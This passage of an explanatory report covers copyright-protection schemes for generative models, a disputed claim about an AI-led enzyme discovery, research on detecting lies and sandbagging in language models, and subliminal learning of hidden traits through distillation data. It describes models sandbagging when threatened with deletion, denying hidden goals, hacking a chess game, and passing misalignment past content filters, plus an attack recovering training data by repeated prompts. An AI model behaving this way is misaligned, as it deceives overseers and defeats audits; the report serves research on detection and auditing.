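Vyas and colleagues also proposed a way to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in half and trains one model on each half. If every copyrighted work occurs in only one half, one of the two models was trained without it. The final model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that the probabilities sum to 1. If only one model has memorised a passage, the final model uses the other's low probability for it, scaled in the same way.

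The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs for that prompt. Scaling them to add up to 1 multiplies each by 1/(1 − TV), so k is −log₂(1 − TV). The final model is at most twice as likely to copy as the safe one when TV is 0.5, but could be 1,000 times as likely when TV is 0.999.

Cohen shows that a model built this way can still reproduce a whole book. Suppose each of the two models contains a lookup table that returns a stored book whenever the prompt describes that book's ideas. The model trained on the book returns it with certainty, while the other, which has never seen it, gives it a probability of, say, 10^−100. The book is then the only output that both models could produce, so its probability after scaling is 1. The bound still holds, but it offers no protection because k is about 332 for this prompt. The user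 has supplied only the book's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

Keeping k small for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a user can send many prompts. Cohen constructs a model that answers each prompt with a 0 or a 1, slightly favouring the corresponding bit of the training data. The safe model gives either answer with equal probability. If k is 0.1, Cohen's model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats a prompt a few thousand times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly learn that bit, and can recover the entire dataset by doing this for every bit.

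These models are artificial, but Cohen also reviews an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators. When they used a target image's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt infringed 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. With optimised prompts, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. The method they attacked differed somewhat from the published one, so Cohen treats the results as strong evidence of a weakness but not proof.

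Legal scholars have a different objection to using near access-freeness as a defence. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that the defence fails. If the output is similar to a training document, the user had access to that document through the model, whatever a different model would have done. Near access-freeness can make copying less likely, but it can't excuse copying that has occurred.

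### The clean room

Engineers sometimes create the missing comparison by writing an independent version. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer write new microcode from the specifications, without seeing Intel's. The new microcode resembled Intel's in many of the same places as NEC's product did, and the judge accepted this as evidence that hardware constraints explained the similarities.

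Cohen's definition of copyright protection applies this idea to people who use a generative model. For each copyrighted work, the clean room is a hypothetical setting in which the developer trained the model without that work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room, their chance of producing something similar to the excluded work is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model. Someone who pastes a novel into the prompt and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition doesn't protect them.

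Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide this protection. A differentially private training method limits how much any one document can affect the result. Adding or removing a document changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The proof also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. Removing a work then means removing at most one document, so the user's chance of copying it is at most e^ε times the clean-room chance, plus δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works in the data gives a total risk of

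κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the risk is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast, who might accept a 10% risk of copying, needs a β of about 3 × 10^−9. A famous novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3 × 10^−17. (Cohen prints 10^−6 and 10^−15, which do not follow from the formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9, so this guarantee is barely achievable for the toast but not for the novel. The formula gives a pessimistic estimate, though, because it counts every copyrighted work as a risk, even those on subjects unrelated to the user's.

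A golden dataset is also hard to make. Removing duplicate files isn't enough, since reviews, parodies and fan fiction can contain protected parts of the same book. Cohen considers the task hopeless for the huge datasets used to train general models, but feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items. A dataset of that size might be enough to adapt an existing model to a new purpose, but the guarantee would not cover works the model had already memorised.

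### What a developer would have to record

An examiner cannot check either definition from an output alone. Each definition compares the real model with one trained on different data, much as noninterference in computer security compares two runs of a program. The examiner therefore needs training records.

| Claim to check | Records needed | What the records can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The output was near access-free | The contents of each half of the data, both trained models, and the user's prompts | Whether the work is similar enough to infringe, and what k is acceptable |
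| Training gave clean-room protection | The full training data, a list of which items derive from the same works, and proof of the privacy settings used in training | Whether the user was blameless |

The user's blamelessness is the weakest point, since Cohen concedes that even the user can't verify it. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the developer pays for copying if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could count the copies, as long as the developer had kept the data. The rule assigns the cost without determining how a particular output came about.

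### The disputed enzyme discovery

A dispute in biology shows how much can depend on such records. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, as an unusual pattern of repeats in DNA. The announcement soon drew controversy, which Hunt (2026) covered for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

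About 950 AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The system that Anthropic announced, whose function is still unknown, has a known enzyme beside a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein.

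Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched unpublished work that his team had been sharing with Claude, according to a New York Times article republished as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) relays Mestre's account that the team had studied the enzymes for four years, had known of the repeats for more than one, and regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. In a later interview with Anadolu Agency, which appears in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said the overlap involved the same genes in the same viruses. Claude had also been able to read project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack.

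Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The reply doesn't make clear whether "transcripts" includes files that Claude read through connected services.

Recul reports that Mestre has not accused Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and told CNN there was no way to show that it had. Mestre thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Mestre told Anadolu Agency that even if Claude had reached the result independently, the right description would be AI-assisted science, because experts had chosen a narrow problem and prepared the data.

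Independent discovery is plausible, since other scientists were working on related systems. Bot Mutiny reports that Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

Mestre's dated drafts and conversations could establish what the Copenhagen team knew, when they knew it, and how closely it matches Anthropic's finding. The initial prompt and the agents' session logs could show how much direction people gave the agents and whether any agent opened outside files. Anthropic's technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but that its authors directed the later analysis. The session logs would not show what Claude had learned in training, so an auditor would also need the training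 data or a trustworthy record of what Anthropic had excluded from it.

In principle, Anthropic could run a clean-room test by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team shared its work. If that model also found the repeats, the team's conversations were not necessary for the discovery, though the model that made the discovery might still have learned from them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

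Anthropic posted a preprint on 11 October. Recul noted on 16 October that outsiders could not compare it with Mestre's work, which was still unpublished. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has stopped using Claude and has called for AI companies to give researchers auditable control over which connected services an agent can access.

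## Can a lie or a held-back answer be told from an honest mistake?

A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes is false. If the speaker believes it is true, the same statement is an honest mistake.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed a language model a chess position and two possible moves. One was a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two moves, and the other was a bishop move that doesn't. When the prompt described the model as a strong player, it chose the sacrifice. When the prompt threatened it with deletion if its rating rose above 1,200, it chose the bishop move and kept to it when the user asked whether that was the best move. A weak player who overlooked the mate could give the same replies.

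| Why the model chooses the bishop move | Does it believe the move is best? | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooks the mate | Yes | An honest mistake |
| It finds the mate but keeps its rating down | No | Sandbagging, and a lie if it claims the move is best |
| It can't judge the position and picks at random | It has no belief | A guess |

Sandbagging doesn't always involve a lie. A model can hold back by stopping early or leaving out its best idea, without stating anything false.

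### How researchers infer what a model believes

Researchers usually infer a model's belief from the answers it gives when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 test cases. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model first answers under pressure, in a role or task that gives it a reason to say something false. It then answers the plain question three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions. If the answers given without pressure agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. If they don't, it records no belief and doesn't count the pressured answer as a lie.

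Suppose the pressured model plays a press officer for a government that promised to keep poverty below 5%, and it writes that the rate was 4%. It lied if its neutral answers were all about 11%, but it was honest but wrong if they were all 4%.

This procedure separates honesty from accuracy, which earlier tests often confused. When Ren and colleagues compared 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The prompts were designed to provoke lies, so the results don't show how often models lie in ordinary use.

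In MASK, another language model labels each reply by working out which answer it commits to. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the model's labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier replies, using wording meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

### When the transcript shows the lie

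The reader of a full transcript has more evidence than an output-only monitor, because the transcript includes the instructions and earlier messages as well as the reply. This is sometimes enough to identify a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of test in MASK. In one of them, the operator's prompt privately gives the model the true facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Anyone who can read both the prompt and the reply can see whether the reply contradicts those facts.

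In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call this a contextual falsehood. They call a falsehood introspective if identifying it requires knowledge about the model that isn't in the transcript. For example, they studied models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One of these models makes up citations when answering questions about AI safety. If a user asks whether it does this, its "no" is a lie, but the same "no" from a model with a different hidden goal is true. If both models word their denials in the same way, no one reading only the transcripts can do better than chance at telling which denial is the lie.

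Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, November 2025) contains lies and honest replies from four openly available models in seven settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four of these settings. In each, the reader lacks a fact about the model.

| Setting | The lie | What the transcript doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself | What is true of the model |
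| Gender Secret | A model trained to assume the user's gender denies knowing it | How the model treats the user in other conversations |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model gives a wrong answer to a biology or computer security question when the context is harmful | Whether it answers correctly in a harmless context |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | Whether it knows |

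Even with records of the model's other answers, the labels can be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked the labels in Harm-Pressure Choice for one of the four models. Their automated reviewer disputed 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. The questions came from an older test, and the researchers suspect that about a third of its answer key is wrong or ambiguous, so a correct answer can be labelled a lie. The reviewer may also have made mistakes, but if every disputed label were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would score only 76.5% balanced accuracy on this data.

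### Training a detector on examples of lies

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, including false statements of fact, sandbagging, made-up explanations and sycophancy. As in MASK, they compared answers given with and without pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with access to the correct answers and other background information, and about a quarter changed.

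Many of the changes involved sycophancy. A user's opinion can change a model's answer at random, towards that opinion or away from it. The original rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, including the random ones. In a related test of whether models judge a text differently when told it is their own, 46% of the labels were unstable under review. GPT-5's verdicts are also uncertain. A human annotator checked about ten examples of each type and agreed with GPT-5 on all of the sycophancy cases but only 60% of the game cases.

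The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained each detector on half of the types of lie and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training, but the detectors reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training.

The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Training them on a task where models denied having an ability helped them detect deliberately weak chess play, where models also claim an inability. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised sandbagging, and adding more types of lie to the training data didn't fix this.

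### When asking a large model works

When asked whether a transcript contained a lie, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, achieved an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Small models scored near chance. Models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at reporting their own lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when someone questions it directly.

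The examples they published suggest why a capable reader can do so well. In the chess example, the transcript with the sandbagged move contains a threat to delete the model and the honest one doesn't, so a reader could tell them apart without knowing any chess. In another setting, a star marks the wrong answer, and the model chooses that answer but gives a reason that doesn't mention the star. Some prompts openly tell the model to lie, which Hopkins and colleagues say makes detection trivial for a monitor that sees the prompt.

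A capable reader may also know the correct answer. In one example, a model correctly names the fastest of four ways to crack a password, then picks a different one after the user mentions wanting to read the boss's email. A large model can recognise that the second answer is wrong and infer from the user's remark that the mistake may be deliberate, but it still can't be sure that the model that gave it knew the correct answer.

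The near-perfect score partly measures how often two language models agree when they apply similar rules to similar text. GPT-5, which assigned the labels, counted a statement as a lie if it conflicted with evidence in the transcript or with the known answer, and was instructed not to infer intent. Some of the detectors' prompts used the same definitions. The score doesn't show that a large model could identify a false denial of a hidden goal, where the transcript may contain no clue.

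### Sandbagging or inability

Sandbagging is especially hard to identify because the examiner has to compare the model's performance with its true ability, which may be unknown. *Propensities Please* (2026) works around this by changing what the model believes about a test. The researchers give the model harmless data-analysis questions but claim that the questions measure a dangerous ability to falsify research results. They then fine-tune the model on documents that support this claim and check whether its score falls. A fall would be evidence of a tendency to sandbag, but wouldn't show that the model had sandbagged on any other test.

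Some detectors look for signs of sandbagging in the wording of the answers. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al., ICLR 2026) tested detectors that turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content and style. A classifier trained on honest and deceptive text then scores the embedding. This method caught 89% of the sandbagging in a test that mixed answers from different models, but 2% when the honest and sandbagged answers came from the same model.

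The classifiers had learned to recognise the models. Suppose every sandbagged answer comes from a model that uses bullet points, and every honest answer comes from one that doesn't. A detector that flags bullet points would appear to work well, but would fail as soon as both kinds of answer came from one model. Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem by showing that the classifiers could also tell apart honest answers from two different models.

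The researchers found a similar flaw in a method where a trusted model rates how suspicious each answer looks. The ratings depended strongly on whether the answer was correct, with a correlation of −0.66. Wrong answers don't identify sandbagging, because a model that lacks the ability also gives them. Lin and colleagues recommend testing detectors on answers from a single model, separating out the effect of correctness, and checking that the detectors don't distinguish two honest models.

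An examiner can get more evidence by asking the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* argues that invented mistakes vary more than mistakes that come from real confusion. For example, a student who has confused two formulas will probably use the wrong one however the examiner words the question, while a student who is faking may make a different mistake each time. The method is to ask paraphrased questions, measure how much the embeddings of the answers differ, and average the results.

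Lin and colleagues report that a consistency check of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. If one case in ten were sandbagging, about 60% of its alerts would be correct. The check could miss a model that always feigned the same mistake, and it might flag an honest model that guessed and so gave inconsistent answers.

Models can learn to underperform without any sign of it in their answers or written reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore suggests that training models to do their best may be more practical than trying to detect underperformance. Such training can remove a shortfall whether or not it was deliberate.

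### Do these examples really contain lies?

Smith and colleagues argue that many examples used to test detectors may not show deception at all. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A poker player does this when bluffing, whereas a stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to the insect, because it may have learned only to give wrong answers when that name appears.

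A model may also not know why it gave an answer. In the test with the star, the process that wrote the explanation may not have had access to the reason for the choice. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model would then be making up a plausible reason, not hiding the real one.

Role-play creates another difficulty, as in the secret service agent case described earlier. Smith and colleagues asked three Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use. Two of them found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have prompted these doubts, so the results don't show that the models had them while answering MASK's prompts.

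In an early version of one Liars' Bench setting, the user claimed that a correct answer about viruses would help them make a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The answer was deliberately false, but the model wasn't trying to deceive the user about it.

The pressure may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this identity, although strong contrary evidence could change its answer. In contrast, the model almost always dropped MASK's fictional roles when told to stop role-playing. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may be sincere. If it is, a test that compares the claim with Gemini's contradictory answer without the prompt would wrongly label it a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts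 that present new evidence for a false claim.

Hollinsworth and colleagues respond to these objections by setting aside intent and asking only whether a model states something it believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

- The transcript contains clear evidence of the fact.
- The model reliably states the fact once the researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
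- The model did well in training that it could have done well in only by learning the fact.

Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and found it promising, partly because falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception. But the approach doesn't settle whether lines in a story count as false statements, and removing the pressure can still change the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that their definition avoids many but not all of the problems. It also excludes statements that are true but misleading.

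A model's behavior can be better evidence of its beliefs than its statements about them. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user was a woman, then asked it to translate a sentence into French whose wording depends on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine forms, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is evidence that the denial was a lie.

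Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check is circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way to detect the lie. Lies they have no way to detect will therefore be missing from the test, and a detector's score may overstate how well it would catch them.

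## Can training data that passes on a hidden trait be told from clean data?

In distillation, a developer trains one language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and a competitor can use it to copy a model without permission. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

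A student model can acquire traits its developer never wanted by training on a teacher model's text, even when that text has nothing to do with the traits. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Unlike steganography, it doesn't require anyone to hide anything on purpose. A developer who reads the training data may find only ordinary numbers or sentences, whether or not the teacher has the traits.

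### A love of owls, passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises their experiments, in which the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main one had four steps:

1. The researchers told the teacher in its prompt that it loved owls.
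2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers. In a later version of the experiment by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, one prompt listed 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher's reply began with 654, 823 and 571.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the prompt about owls, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

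Students named the teacher's favourite animal (or, in some runs, tree) more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The trait also passed through computer code.

In another experiment, the teacher was a misaligned model, one that tends to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still produced harmful answers. Hughes (2026) quotes one in the headline of a news report: *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Feng and colleagues note that human readers and language models acting as judges find little or no trace of the trait in data of this kind.

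### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between copies of the same model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. It concerns a teacher model and a student model that start with identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If training changes the teacher's parameters slightly, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, the student's parameters can't move away from the teacher's and usually move closer, whatever the outputs are about.

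A change Δ in the teacher's parameters changes the outputs used to train the student by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error on those outputs, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step and Δ, which measures their overlap, is η‖JΔ‖². It is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs.

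Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls equals a, and its score for the number 654 equals a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its score for 654 to 1. A student that learns only to match this score will raise a and b equally until each is 0.5, so it ends up liking owls half as much as the teacher does. In a different model, the score for 654 might depend on b and a third parameter, c, so matching it would leave a at 0.

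Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that didn't stand for anything. The researchers trained the teacher on labelled digits, then trained a student from the same starting point to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify digits, although its training included no images of them.

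The theorem covers only one step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned, especially if the teacher has moved far. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment lasts through training in the digit network and contributes to the transfer.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, because only its prompt was changed, not its parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for such cases. A prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector, one fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations, and the student learns that vector from the data. When the researchers removed the vector's effect while generating the data, the student no longer picked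 up the trait.

### Students built on a different model

Transfer between different models happens, but it is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differ in their random starting values, the order of their original training data, or both. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

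| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four counts were far above chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

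Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between larger models. They trained two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student built on Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student built on Meta's Llama named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

### Transfer through faithful paraphrases

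In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed in advance. They told an animal-loving GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning. The researchers discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, as well as any that contained words related to the animal.

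They then trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Compared with students of a teacher that had no favourite, these students' preference was 19.1 percentage points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The increases for elephants and wolves were less than 3 points each, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

Students picked up the trait even when the text contradicted it. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, the preference did not rise significantly, so training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the increase.

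Gisler and colleagues looked for clues that their filters had missed. The word "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, but each use fitted its sentence. A second judge flagged some paraphrases, and a manual check found that seven of them, about 0.3% of the accepted sample, softened or reversed a criticism of dolphins. The researchers still can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, and they didn't have people rate the paraphrases for faithfulness.

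### Does the effect depend on one training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of a cheap way to fine-tune models. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix of parameters, W₀, and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the correction, where r is the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

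Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists from each teacher and found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on using the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) in training and testing. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% with no prompt and 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

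Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them, when low ranks need larger rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 lists named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank tested acquired the trait strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned students.

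They suggest that a love of cats is a simple change that explains many of the teacher's choices at once. A student with few adjustable numbers is more likely to find it, while one that can adjust all its numbers may memorise individual lists instead. More lists make memorising harder, which fits the finding that repeated training on the same 10,000 lists helped higher-rank students less than adding new lists did.

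Two other groups saw traits transfer with full fine-tuning. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, needed only 10,000 lists, but they gave the teacher its bias with a steering vector instead of a prompt, which produces a stronger effect. Tang and colleagues saw the transfer in Pythia.

LoRA is therefore not necessary, but the experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Feng and colleagues also found almost no transfer with full fine-tuning when the teacher's trait came only from a prompt and the dataset was small. Their results don't contradict the finding about matching prompts, because they tested students under the same default prompt as in training. They chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rates at which students best predicted unseen number lists, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs barely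 transferred at any rank.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for owls is harmless and simple, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The same method failed with a student from a different model family.

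In the second test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had trained on, and never to prompts with men's names. In the third test, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers not steered to cheat.

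In the chess test and the main French test, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text. Training on text alone took 4.5 million number sequences to pass on the French habit, which peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

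### What a content filter can and can't do

A filter can remove hints that have a recognisable meaning. Feng and colleagues examined data from an earlier experiment, in which a teacher that favoured Catholicism answered ordinary instructions and a language model removed the answers that gave this away. About one remaining answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these answers but only 2% of the others. When the researchers generated new data and filtered them with Gemini, students trained at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often, so the filter weakened the transfer but didn't stop it.

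The number lists contain no hints of the teacher's trait, but they can't be statistically identical to clean ones. If a teacher model with a preference for owls and a neutral one produced lists from the same distribution, students trained on those lists in the same way would behave alike on average, and the preference could not pass on. The two kinds of dataset must therefore differ statistically at least as much as the students trained on them.

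Suppose an auditor trains a student on a suspect dataset, asks it once for its favourite animal, and flags the dataset if the answer is "owl". If students trained on owl datasets give that answer 60% of the time and students trained on clean ones give it 12% of the time, the auditor flags 60% of the owl datasets and passes 88% of the clean ones. The balanced accuracy is 74%, so the total variation distance between owl and clean datasets is at least 0.48.

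Filters miss this difference because it is spread over thousands of lists and because general knowledge doesn't reveal which numbers matter. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared but removing any meaningful order. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% survived. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers in each reply destroyed the signal.

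An auditor who has the right base model can recover more. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the base model and trained a single vector to help it reproduce the suspect lists. This vector closely matched the one that had steered the teacher, and it made the model produce text from which another model could describe the bias. They tested this only on steered teachers, whose bias came from a single vector, so the method may work less well on other teachers.

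Training a test student also reveals a hidden trait only if the auditor's prompts trigger it. An auditor who never used a woman's name would miss the habit of answering in French.

### What a record of the source adds

Dataset provenance is a record of where the data came from and what was done to it. A list of numbers could come from an owl-loving teacher or a neutral one, but the record can show which teacher wrote it and what prompt that teacher was given. The developer can then test the teacher itself, where the trait is easier to find than in its lists. The record also shows which base model to use for a test student, and whether the real student is at risk because it will share that model. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and evaluating the teacher may still work where filters fail, but they didn't test either.

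Data from a bad teacher may not pass anything on, as the many failed transfers show, and data from a good teacher, or from none, aren't necessarily safe. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated uniformly random numbers without a teacher. They calculated how each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then excluded selected numbers from the training signal, which changed the animal the model named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model with different random starting values.

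Text that people wrote can also pass on a hidden trait if it is selected in a certain way. Feng and colleagues took pairs of answers from existing collections, including Stack Exchange, and kept those where a prompt about loving owls most increased a model's preference for the better-rated answer. Training on the selected pairs passed on the love of owls. A record of authorship would list only the original writers, so it also needs to include how the data was selected.

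Whether a dataset passes on a hidden trait can depend on the data it is mixed with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model without this training. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 16%. The clean examples had taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with that prompt. An auditor who tested each dataset separately would have found little wrong, and would need a record of the whole mixture to test them together.

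## When does the harm lie in who gets an answer or what it is combined with?

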